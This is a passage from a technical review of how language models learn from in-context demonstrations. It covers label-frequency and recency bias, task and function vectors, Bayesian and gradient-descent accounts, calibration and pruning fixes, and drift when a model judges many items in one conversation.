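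So a stronger pull in nats doesn't necessarily change more answers, because whatever opposes it may have grown too. The heads that Gao and Gao found in the base model still preserved 79% of the demonstration part after tuning. This suggests that tuning mostly amplified existing components, but Gao and Gao tested only one model.

### Override or addition?

The best evidence for something like an override is that some heads reduce the influence of word meaning. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, removing the heads in layers 16 to 27 outside the identified set raised the word-meaning part by 4.93 nats and lowered the demonstration part by 0.27. These heads therefore leave the demonstrations with less to overcome in the intact model.

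The heads hold back word meaning about as strongly when it agrees with the demonstrations as when it conflicts with them. Adding the two changes gives the effect on prompts with natural labels, +4.66 nats, and subtracting them gives the effect on prompts with exchanged labels, −5.20 nats. An override should act mainly when the demonstrations contradict the words, so the heads work more like a constant limit on the contribution of word meaning than like a response to conflict.

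On this evidence, the model is better described as adding two contributions together than as reaching an answer and then overriding it. Addition explains why the contributions can cancel out, why more demonstrations shift the balance gradually, and why the middle layers lose their lead when the labels have no meaning. This description is only an approximation, because meaningful labels also strengthen the contribution from the demonstrations, and the two contributions share some attention heads.

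For the film reviews, a lens reading could put "negative" ahead in the middle layers because the ninth review's contribution to the total has been added before most of the labels' contribution. The early lead would therefore not show that the model judged the review correctly and then overrode that judgment to match the six positive labels. Gao and Gao's balanced prompts don't measure this case directly, because with six positive labels out of eight, the labels' contribution would also include a general pull toward "positive".

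## Is the model inferring a task rather than copying labels?

If a model adds the influence of the demonstrations to the meaning of the label words, random labels should do little harm. They support the right and wrong answers about equally, so the meaning of the label words determines the model's answer. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that random labels did little harm. They tested six language models with 0.8 billion to 175 billion weights on up to 26 datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification tasks.

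Min and colleagues suggested more broadly that a model may use its examples to recognize a task it already knows from training, rather than to learn a new one. The demonstrations would then only show what the texts look like, which labels are possible and how the prompt is laid out. All three mattered in their tests. Replacing the demonstrations' texts with random sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups they compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Giving only the texts or only the labels worked about as badly as giving no demonstrations, or worse.

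On this view, the model may lean toward the most common label in the prompt because it is inferring how common each label is in the task. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that random labels did even less harm when they followed the task's true label frequencies than when all labels were equally common.

Later results showed that the pairing of texts and labels matters more than these averages suggest. Min and colleagues report that GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news, and that classification fell by nearly 10 points when all the labels were wrong. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues (2022), in which reversed labels hurt classification substantially. When Liu repeated the random-label test on the four-animal task, accuracy fell from 78–92% to 45–73%. Models can also learn pairings with made-up labels, as Gao and Gao's models did. A model can therefore do a familiar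 task without correct examples, but the random-label results don't show that it ignores the examples it gets.

### Replacing the demonstrations with one vector

The best evidence for task inference comes from experiments that remove the demonstrations and keep only a vector computed from them. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". Their procedure had five steps:

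1. Run the model on the demonstrations, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →".
2. Save the state at the last arrow after some middle layer L.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →".
4. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's state with the saved one.
5. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The dummy query keeps the answer to the real query out of the saved state, which Hendel and colleagues call a task vector. In seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the full prompt's accuracy on 18 simple tasks. The query alone reached only 10–20%.

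A task vector can also override demonstrations that are still in the prompt. When the demonstrations showed picking the last item of a list but the inserted vector came from a prompt for picking the first, LLaMA-7B picked the first item 78% of the time. When the demonstrations showed past tenses and the vector was for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Reading the vectors with the logit lens sometimes produced words that described the task. For example, "English" ranked highly for the vector for translating French into English, although that word was not in the prompt.

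Copying a label can't explain these results, because "Yellow" appears nowhere in the prompt. They are only indirect evidence about film reviews, though, because both possible answers appear several times in those prompts. Hendel and colleagues' tasks were also familiar from training, unlike the arbitrary pairing of "foo" with favourable reviews.

Todd and colleagues (2024) developed a related method that finds the attention heads responsible. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe and apply it. They first average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffle the labels in other prompts for that task, which makes the demonstrations useless, and replace the head's output there with the average. The head's score is the resulting gain for the correct answer y:

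score = P(y | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the highest scores. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to the state a third of the way through the network, it restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in most of their models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

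Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. On 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. In the smallest model,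 removing either group had about the same effect.

The losses that Crosbie and Shutova found may partly reflect the loss of function vectors, because they didn't separate out induction heads that also carry them. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar loss when they didn't exclude these overlapping heads, and they attribute most of it to them.

Yet the comparison favours function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, which is closer to what the test measures than the induction score, which measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, so the heads aren't just suited to particular tasks, but this advantage remains. In addition, most of the tasks asked for a new word, such as an antonym, a capital or a translation, and only a few asked for a choice between labels.

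Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the improvement in prediction from the 50th to the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed in larger models. Which heads seem to matter more in a model can therefore depend on how in-context learning is defined.

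Function-vector heads may also develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the network learn the function-vector mechanism.

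In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations in three models based on a 3-billion-weight design. They used an ordinary transformer, a grown model, which starts training with few layers and gains more when developers duplicate some of them, and a looped model, which applies the same block of layers twice in each pass. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger reduction in the difference between early and late tokens. The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did.

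Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. The older measure is flawed because it takes the difference between the 50th and the 500th token, which cancels out damage that is equally large at both. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for later tokens.

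### Can a task vector contain six "positive" labels and two "negative" ones?

A task vector could encode label frequencies as well as the task. If some heads copy labels in proportion to their number, their average output over prompts with six positive and two negative reviews is three quarters "positive". Adding that average to a new prompt would make the model more likely to answer "positive", whatever the query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. If that combination gave all eight reviews similar weights, it would also lean toward "positive".

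Neither Hendel and colleagues nor Yin and Steinhardt varied the share of each label and recorded how the vector changed, so they didn't test whether it is biased toward one label. The usual standard of success wouldn't reveal such a bias either. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as formed if it performs about as well as the demonstrations and better than no demonstrations, and a biased vector could meet that standard too.

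The missing experiment would take one task vector from the prompt with six positive labels and another from the balanced prompt, using the same dummy review in both, and insert each before a favourable and an unfavourable query. If the vector carries the label frequencies, the first should give a lower margin for "negative" than the second, by about the same amount on both queries. If the margins don't differ, the bias toward the more frequent label enters after layer L or doesn't pass through this vector. Equal margins are plausible for Qwen3-4B, where Gao and Gao found reader heads collecting labels from layer 21 onward.

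### The label frequencies as part of the task

The Bayesian account describes what a model that infers the task should answer, whichever heads do the work. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can infer that names lead to nationalities and answer "Polish". Xie and colleagues call the hidden property a concept and write the prediction as an average over all concepts:

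P(answer | prompt) = ∫ P(answer | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each demonstration changes the second factor, the probability of each concept given the prompt. After n examples, the ratio of the prompt's likelihood under a wrong concept to its likelihood under the right one is exp(n · r), where r is the average log of the ratio per example. If r is −0.5, eight examples reduce the ratio to e⁻⁴, or about 2%. A prompt also joins unrelated examples, unlike ordinary documents, and this can mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal with enough examples if each one provides more information about the concept than the joins take away.

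In this account, the texts of the demonstrations are also evidence about the task, which could explain why unrelated texts hurt Min and colleagues' models more than random labels did. However, the proof makes the strong assumptions that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, that the model has learned it perfectly, and that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts in that mixture. Han and colleagues derived their similarity-weighted vote from a similar assumption, so inferring a task and voting among examples can lead to the same answer.

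Suppose the concept includes the share of positive reviews, and that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first example. After k positive labels out of n, the probability that the next label is positive is

P(next is positive) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same rule that Edelman and colleagues' networks learned for two tokens. Six positive labels out of eight give 7/10, so before reading the ninth review, the odds of "negative" are 3 to 7. In the running example, balanced labels led to a P(negative) of 0.80, so the review itself must provide evidence of 4 to 1 for "negative". Multiplying the two gives 12 to 7, or 63%. The table shows the result for other mixes:

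| Positive labels out of eight | P(positive) before reading the review | P(negative) after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% |
| 6 | 70% | 63% |
| 7 | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 90% | 31% |

A fall from 80% to 63%, a shift of 0.85 nats, is therefore reasonable if the demonstrations are a fair sample. The invented model shifted by 1.39 nats, to 50%. That would be right only if 80% of reviews were positive, and only 75% of the reviews in the prompt are. By this standard, the model gives the labels too much weight, though more than half of its shift is justified.

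With eight positive labels, the ideal reader calls this unfavourable review "positive", along with every other review whose evidence for "negative" is weaker than 9 to 1. Zero accuracy on such reviews is therefore not enough to refute the Bayesian account. A sudden fall in accuracy is not enough either. A review with evidence of 5 to 1 gets the right label with seven positive demonstrations and the wrong one with eight. If all the reviews were like this one, one more positive label would drop accuracy from 100% to 0%, although the probability of "negative" would fall only from 56% to 36%.

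### Coin flips

Probabilities allow a stricter test, and coin flips are convenient because the earlier results are the only clue in the text. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first asked models for a flip without any examples, and every model favoured heads. Telling the models how biased the coin was had little effect on those without instruction tuning, which mostly gave heads a probability of 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Showing them earlier flips worked better. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, though some error remained even after 100.

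Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through. It landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. An ideal reader who believes that the coin never changes would adapt too slowly to match the models. The models' predictions fitted better if older flips gradually lost weight, so that each new flip changed the counts as follows:

heads ← γ · heads + 1 if the flip is heads, and tails ← γ · tails + 1 if it is tails

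With γ = 1, all flips count equally. With γ below 1, the estimate gives more weight to recent flips, and in some cases such a value fitted the models' predictions almost perfectly.

The same rule would produce recency bias in the film reviews. With an invented γ of 0.8 and both counts starting at 1, P(negative) for the ninth review is 76% if the two negative reviews come last and 40% if they come first. Discounting earlier reviews makes sense when the share of positive reviews changes over time, but not when the reviews have been shuffled.

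Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the models' initial preference for heads rather than to how they update. They also report that the size of the attention weights had a negligible effect on updating. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention simply takes a vote among earlier examples, though predicting a coin flip doesn't involve comparing a query with earlier texts.

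Larger models can do worse at this task by making predictions that are too extreme, which matters for majority label bias. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 flips one at a time to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion weights and compared each prediction with the formula above. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones separated the coins more clearly but often predicted close to 0% or 100% when the formula gave something more moderate. Part of the error came from the format, since the smaller models sometimes gave visibly different predictions when all the flips arrived in one prompt.

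In another test, Samanta and colleagues had models identify which of four types a user belonged to from the user's film ratings, then predict the user's rating for another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions didn't reliably improve, so a model that infers a task correctly may still not use the inference well.

### Beliefs that should not drift on average

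An ideal reader can't expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. After six positive labels out of eight, the probability of another is 0.70. If the next label is positive, the probability rises to 8/11, or 0.73, and if it is negative, it falls to 7/11, or 0.64. The average of these two, weighted by how likely each is, is again 0.70:

0.70 · 8/11 + 0.30 · 7/11 = 0.70

Statisticians call this the martingale property. A model that moved to 0.80 after a positive label and 0.60 after a negative one would violate it, because its average would be 0.74. Such a model's predictions could shift further toward one label as it generated more labels, without any new evidence.

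*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) examines models from this perspective. According to a review of the research in *AutoElicit* (2024), there is evidence that language models violate the martingale property, and that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. The argument applies to exchangeable data, meaning examples whose order carries no information. The discounting rule for coin flips passes the average test above, but its predictions depend on the order of the flips, so it isn't the ideal rule for exchangeable data either. Gupta and colleagues' results are compatible with this argument if models update in roughly the right direction but not by exactly the right amount.

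*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) links beliefs to vectors. Its experiments combined different numbers of examples with activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal states. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the desired behaviour became more likely along an S-shaped curve, which corresponds to

log-odds = a + b · N^(1 − α)

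where N is the number of examples. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount of evidence, as for an ideal reader of independent examples. If it were 0.5, 16 examples would add only twice as much as four. The steering vector shifted the curve, as if it had changed the model's belief before the examples arrived. A curve fitted to part of the data also predicted results for steering strengths left out of the fit. That makes the account more than a metaphor, but a good fit to the model's answers doesn't show that any internal state represents a belief.

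### Do eight identical labels refute the Bayesian account?

Liu argues that the collapse after eight identical labels is inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' account, partly because Qwen3-8B's accuracy drops suddenly with the eighth "cat" label. But a smooth update can also produce a sudden drop, as the film-review example shows.

Liu's probabilities are a better test. In the version with four animals, the uniform prior gives each label a share of (count + 1)/(8 + 4). With two demonstrations of each animal, "dog" and "cat" both get 3/12. With eight "cat" labels, "dog" gets 1/12 and "cat" gets 9/12. The odds of "dog" against all other answers can then fall by at most a factor of nine, which sets a lower limit for its probability:

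| Model | P("dog") with balanced labels | Lower limit with eight "cat" labels | Measured with eight "cat" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 32.7% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.0% | 33.6% | 1.2% |

Pythia-1B comes close to the limit, but the other two models moved much further than a reader with a uniform prior would. This is evidence against that particular prior. A reader might also think the task might have only one answer. Eight "cat" labels are 165 times as likely if "cat" is the only answer as under the uniform prior, so even a small initial probability for such tasks would lower the limit sharply.

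Being able to choose the prior helps defend the account but also weakens it, because some prior will fit almost any result. Researchers could test the account by estimating the prior from prompts with four or six identical labels, then using it to predict the probability after eight.

Liu also argues that in the prompts with five different nonsense words as labels, the words fit no coherent task, so a Bayesian reader should treat them as uninformative and return to sensible answers such as "dog". But eight demonstrations without a sensible label are good evidence that the task doesn't use sensible labels. With a uniform prior on the share of sensible labels, a sensible label would still have a 10% chance of appearing next. The model gave "dog" less than 0.2%, so the size of the effect again depends on the prior.

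Liu's last argument rests on the lens readings from the middle layers, but the Bayesian account describes only how answers should depend on prompts, not what happens in the layers. Liu grants this elsewhere in the paper, saying he doesn't contest such accounts as descriptions of what the model computes. Gupta and colleagues also say their claim is only that models' predictions may behave in a Bayesian way, without the models being explicitly Bayesian.

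Given this reply, evidence about layers doesn't count against the account, but the account also doesn't identify which mechanism is at work. Reader heads that weigh labels by class can approximate Bayes' rule, and so could a task vector that includes the label frequencies. Xie and colleagues even found in-context learning in LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads.

### Gradient descent inside the network

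According to the gradient-descent account, a transformer's layers do something similar to training while they process the prompt. Gradient descent trains a model by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its errors. In this account, the model being trained would be a small, temporary one represented in the transformer's internal states, and the demonstrations would be its training data.

Suppose the temporary model scores a review x as w · x, and that "positive" counts as +1 and "negative" as −1. If its weights w start at zero, one step that reduces the squared error gives

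w = η Σ y(i) x(i), so the score of a new review is η Σ y(i) (x(i) · x)

where η is the size of the step. Each label counts according to the similarity between its review and the new one, so a single step amounts to another similarity-weighted vote. It also produces a pull toward the prevailing label. If every review's vector contains a constant entry of 1, that entry adds η · (6 − 2) = 4η to the score of any new review.

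More steps can remove this pull. If another entry is +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, the temporary model can fit all eight labels with that entry alone, without the constant. Majority label bias would then be a sign that learning stopped too early.

The evidence for this account comes mostly from much simpler tasks. Hendel and colleagues cite studies in which transformers trained from scratch on linear regression learned a procedure similar to gradient descent. Kapl and colleagues also describe such findings as limited to restricted regression settings. Dai and colleagues (2022) reported a connection to gradient descent in language models on classification tasks, but Hendel and colleagues point out that such research usually assumes a known set of parameters for gradient descent to adjust. It isn't clear what those parameters would be in a language model that labels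 film reviews.

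## What does correcting the bias reveal about its cause?

A correction works only if the bias has roughly the form the correction assumes. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed along with their three biases, assumes that the prompt and the model's existing preferences shift every answer by the same amount, so one can measure the shift once and remove it. Other methods change attention heads, feed-forward layers or single neurons, so their results also give evidence about where in the network the bias arises.

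### Dividing out the answer to "N/A"

Calibration keeps the demonstrations but replaces the query with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label 50%. After one negative and one positive review, in that order, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Zhao and colleagues divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty input and chose the label with the higher result:

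score(label) = P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A")

For the margin, this division is a subtraction:

corrected margin = margin on the review − margin on "N/A"

With two labels, the correction is the same as moving the cutoff for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, the correction used the average probabilities from three empty inputs. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

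Suppose the prompt with six positive and two negative reviews gives "N/A" a P(negative) of 0.20, a margin of −1.39 nats. The unfavourable ninth review has a P(negative) of 0.50. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 for "negative" and 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 for "positive", a ratio of 4 to 1, which brings P(negative) back to 0.80. The same correction moves the favourable review's margin from −2.77 to −1.39, so both reviews now match their results under the balanced prompt.

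Subtraction can't separate two reviews with the same margin, so if calibration restores accuracy on both classes, the model's margins must already have differed between them. But the bias need not have shifted every query equally. In the earlier example of a selective head (g = 2.77, L = ln 3), the extra positive labels shift the unfavourable review's margin towards positive by 1.39 nats and the favourable one's by only 0.83. "N/A" matches neither class, so the head would attend to all labels equally and produce a margin of −1.39. Subtracting this would give corrected margins of +1.39 for the unfavourable review and −0.83 for the favourable one. Both answers would be right, although the correction would be too large for the favourable review.

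Calibration also removes the effects of different causes at the same time. Majority label bias can't explain the 61.8%, because each label appeared once. The last label was "positive", so recency bias could explain the figure, but so could the model's existing preference for that word.

Some of the shift may be reasonable. An ideal reader who took the eight reviews as a fair sample would give "N/A" a 70% chance of being positive, and calibration would remove that reasonable shift too. Removing it helps on a test set with equal classes but hurts if most new reviews are positive.

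### Better estimates of the shift

"N/A" is not a neutral input for every task. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with it left the model biased toward "positive" on sentiment tasks. Their domain-context calibration uses random words from the task's own texts instead, which also removes the preference that comes from the task's vocabulary. These are GPT-J's average scores on the three sets of tweets where that preference was strong:

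| Demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |

Domain-context calibration added 9.9 points without any demonstrations and 13.4 points with eight. Much of the bias it corrected therefore wasn't priming.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate the shift from the model's average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled queries instead of artificial inputs. However, a batch of mostly favourable reviews can be mistaken for a model bias toward "positive".

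Reif and Schwartz compared ten models and found that contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and made label bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models. The version that uses domain words often helped, but it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more demonstrations. Their own method, which estimates the shift from the model's predictions on the demonstrations, did better than both. Some of the failures therefore came from measuring the shift on meaningless text, not from assuming that a common shift exists.

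### When one shift doesn't fit

Liu applied contextual calibration to Pythia-1B after prompts in which every example had the same label. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on dogs and cats, but stayed at 0% on a negation task. Liu concludes that the arithmetic errors were entirely due to label bias, and that 40 points of the effect on dogs and cats remained after calibration.

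Those 40 points are the distance to a perfect score, which the model didn't reach with balanced labels either. Liu's figures for its accuracy with balanced labels range from 56% to 80%. Calibration removed the whole effect of the identical labels if the lowest figure is the baseline, but left 20 points of it if the highest is.

The other two results are also hard to interpret. If Liu again counted only queries whose answer differed from the label in the prompt, any large enough shift would score 100%, even if the model could no longer tell the classes apart. The 0% on negation would then mean that the shift measured on the empty input was too small to correct the answers to the real queries. The labels may have biased the model more on those queries than on the empty input, or the model may already have been bad at negation.

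Researchers have also tested whether known label biases explain skewed predictions in a practical task. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, had Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B decide whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly. Half of the extracts in each of four datasets did. The prompts contained no demonstrations, two fixed ones, or the three labelled incidents most similar to the query. The researchers called a combination of model, dataset and prompt degenerate if the model flagged more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the extracts:

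| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar incidents | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Batch calibration can leave predictions this skewed because it sets the cutoff at the average probability rather than the median. If a model gives nine of ten extracts a 99% probability of an anomaly and the tenth 40%, the average is 93%, so batch calibration still flags nine. When a model gives most extracts nearly the same score, the scores provide little information for separating them, wherever the cutoff is.

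The skew that appears without demonstrations can't come from priming. Its direction may depend on the logs. In single runs without demonstrations, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both flagged too many extracts on the same two datasets and too few on the other two. This pattern resembles domain-label bias, which neither correction was designed to separate from other biases.

Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed preference for one label doesn't reproduce the benefit of showing similar incidents. But their result is compatible with the labels strongly influencing the model's answers. The retrieved labels change with the query, so a model that simply followed the majority of the three retrieved labels could give balanced and often correct answers. If so, calibration may have made two of those combinations degenerate by removing a useful influence.

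### Changing what the heads copy

Yu and Ananiadou amplified the rarer label by taking what the twelve influential heads copied from it, multiplying that by 0.03 times the ratio of the label counts, and adding the result to the model's final state. With six positive and two negative reviews, the ratio is 3, so the factor would be 0.09.

Across Llama-7B and GPT-J, correcting the bias made the changes in accuracy from deleting one demonstration 22% smaller on average. Llama's combined change on film reviews fell from 19 to 15 percentage points, but GPT-J's on financial news rose from 4 to 6.

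The correction for recency gives more evidence about the cause, because it removes the effect of position from the heads' attention instead of adding support for a label. It reduced the variation in attention across orders of the demonstrations by about 40%, but reduced the variation in accuracy by only 17% on average. The reductions of 22% and 17% are in how much accuracy varied, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell overall.

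### Removing components that favour one label

*UniBias* removes attention heads and feed-forward vectors that meet three conditions: they contribute strongly to the label scores, they favour some labels on average, and their contribution hardly changes with the query. A search over thresholds picks the set whose removal makes the average label scores most even, using 20 labelled examples per class. These are accuracies for Llama-2 7B, in percent:

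| Components removed | Film reviews | Question types | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 72.9 | 67.1 |
| Feed-forward vectors | 94.2 | 73.0 | 68.4 |
| Attention heads | 94.2 | 80.7 | 69.7 |
| Both | 94.5 | 80.8 | 70.5 |

Each prompt contained one demonstration per class, so accuracy with balanced prompts improved. For the same reason, the results don't test majority label bias.

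On film reviews, removing either kind of component alone gave almost all of the gain, and domain-context calibration did about as well (94.2%) without changing the network. We would expect this if the bias were mostly a shift, since accuracy can't improve much more once the cutoff is near the right place. The gain therefore doesn't show which component caused the shift, because removing one that favours "positive" can compensate for a preference that arose elsewhere.

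For question types, removing heads helped a great deal, while removing feed-forward vectors hardly helped and domain-context calibration reached only 77.2%. Some of the harmful heads also seem to be shared between tasks, since removing a common set raised average accuracy on six datasets from 70.8% to 74.0%. Choosing components separately for each dataset raised it to 74.8%.

The third condition limits what the method can find. A reader head might attend to six "positive" labels whatever the review, but somewhat less when the review is unfavourable. Its output would then change with the query, so the method might leave the head in place even if it caused much of the bias.

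### Copying neurons

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) looked for individual neurons that make a model repeat an answer from the prompt. Its vowel-counting task used prompts such as "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", where the answer is 3. A wrong answer counted as copying if it was one of the answers shown, here 1 or 2.

The researchers scored each neuron on prompts with copying errors by raising it from zero to its normal value in small steps and adding up its effect on the difference in probability between the copied answers and the correct one. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They chose the layer and the share of neurons to set to zero, from 1% to 10%, by accuracy on additional vowel-counting examples.

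Ali and colleagues report that removing the same neurons also improved performance on a wide range of tasks besides vowel counting, such as forming plurals, and improved the models' task vectors. This supports the idea that some copying is separate from working out the task and competes with it. The method also worked on Mamba, a type of network without attention heads, so a tendency to copy answers doesn't depend on transformers' attention mechanism.

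Their definition of copying fits the film reviews poorly because, when both labels appear in the prompt, every wrong choice between them counts as copying, whether the model followed the majority or misunderstood the review. In vowel counting, the correct answer was missing from the prompts they used to find the neurons. Those neurons may therefore raise the probability of any answer already shown. That would make both "positive" and "negative" more likely, but it wouldn't explain why the more frequent label gains more.

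### Training attention toward the right labels

If errors arise because heads attend to the wrong labels, training the heads to attend to the right ones should correct them. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, trained only the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend. Their training objective never used the model's answer. For each head that already put much of its attention on labels, they minimized

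loss = A · Σ a(j) over labels of other classes + B · Σ (1 − a(i)) over labels of the query's class

where a is the attention that a label receives from the last position, and A and B set the weight of the two parts. They used 512 training examples per dataset, with four demonstrations each.

Attention training raised average accuracy over eight datasets in all nine models, for example from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama-3-8B. Contextual calibration lowered the average in all nine. In Llama-3-8B, calibration cut accuracy on financial news from 75.8% to 44.0%, while attention training raised it to 94.0%. Calibration may have lowered accuracy there because its placeholder input, "N/A", looks like neutral news, which led it to penalize the label "neutral".

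Redirecting attention can therefore correct errors that this calibration can't. It also made answers depend less on the choice of demonstrations. Cho and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the same queries with different demonstrations, and redirecting attention raised the share of answers that matched its most common answer to each query from 77% to 92%. Even when no demonstration had the right label, the trained models did better than before training, and their label-reading heads were almost inactive.

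These gains don't show that misplaced attention caused the original errors. The training used correct labels and changed attention throughout the network, including in earlier layers that gather information about each text. The models may have become better at recognizing the classes, which would help even if they favored frequent labels as much as before.

Tests on other datasets support this reading. After training on one dataset, all four models tested became less accurate on the others, with accuracy falling by 1.7 points in Llama-3-8B and 10.3 in Qwen2.5-32B. If the training had mainly removed a general pull toward frequent or recent labels, accuracy on those datasets should have risen too.

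## Do these mechanisms explain drift in a series of judgements?

A model that judges many items in one conversation creates its own demonstrations. When it reaches the eleventh code submission, the prompt contains ten others, each followed by a verdict, like the labelled reviews in the film-review prompt. Companies that use language models to check code, moderate comments or mark exams have a reason to do this because one long conversation costs less than a new one for every item.

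In ordinary use, the verdicts mostly fit the submissions, so a run of "no" verdicts usually comes with a run of bad submissions. If the model then judges the eleventh submission differently than it would have judged it alone, the cause could be the earlier verdicts or the earlier submissions.

### Twelve models after scripted histories

*AMEL* measured this shift in twelve models from five providers, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered yes/no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question had seven clearly good test items, seven clearly bad ones and seven borderline ones. A model judged each item ten times on its own and ten times after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges. The answers in these histories were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The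 author scripted the histories and gave the correct answer for every earlier item.

The measure was

bias score = P(r with history) − P(r without history)

where r is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two kinds. The average was −0.054, or about five percentage points. Divided by the standard deviation of the scores, this gives a Cohen's d of −0.17, which is a small effect. Ten of the twelve models had an average that differed significantly from zero, and a history changed the model's most frequent answer in 15.3% of all combinations of model, item and history.

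The direction of the shift is less clear than its size. The paper's discussion treats a negative score as a move toward "no", but by its own formula, a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means that "no" became less likely:

| History | Average bias score | Change according to the formula | Change according to the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "yes" up 11 points | "no" up 11 points |
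| Evenly split | −0.101 | "yes" up 10 points | "no" up 10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" up 5 points | "yes" up 5 points |

Other results in the paper support the formula. Without any history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" a probability of 0.13 as the first token of its answer on the code items, and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 0.14. Mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories both raised that probability. On the same items, an evenly split history produced bias scores of −0.30 and −0.45. These scores cannot be drops in the probability of "yes", because it started too low to fall by 0.30 or 0.45.

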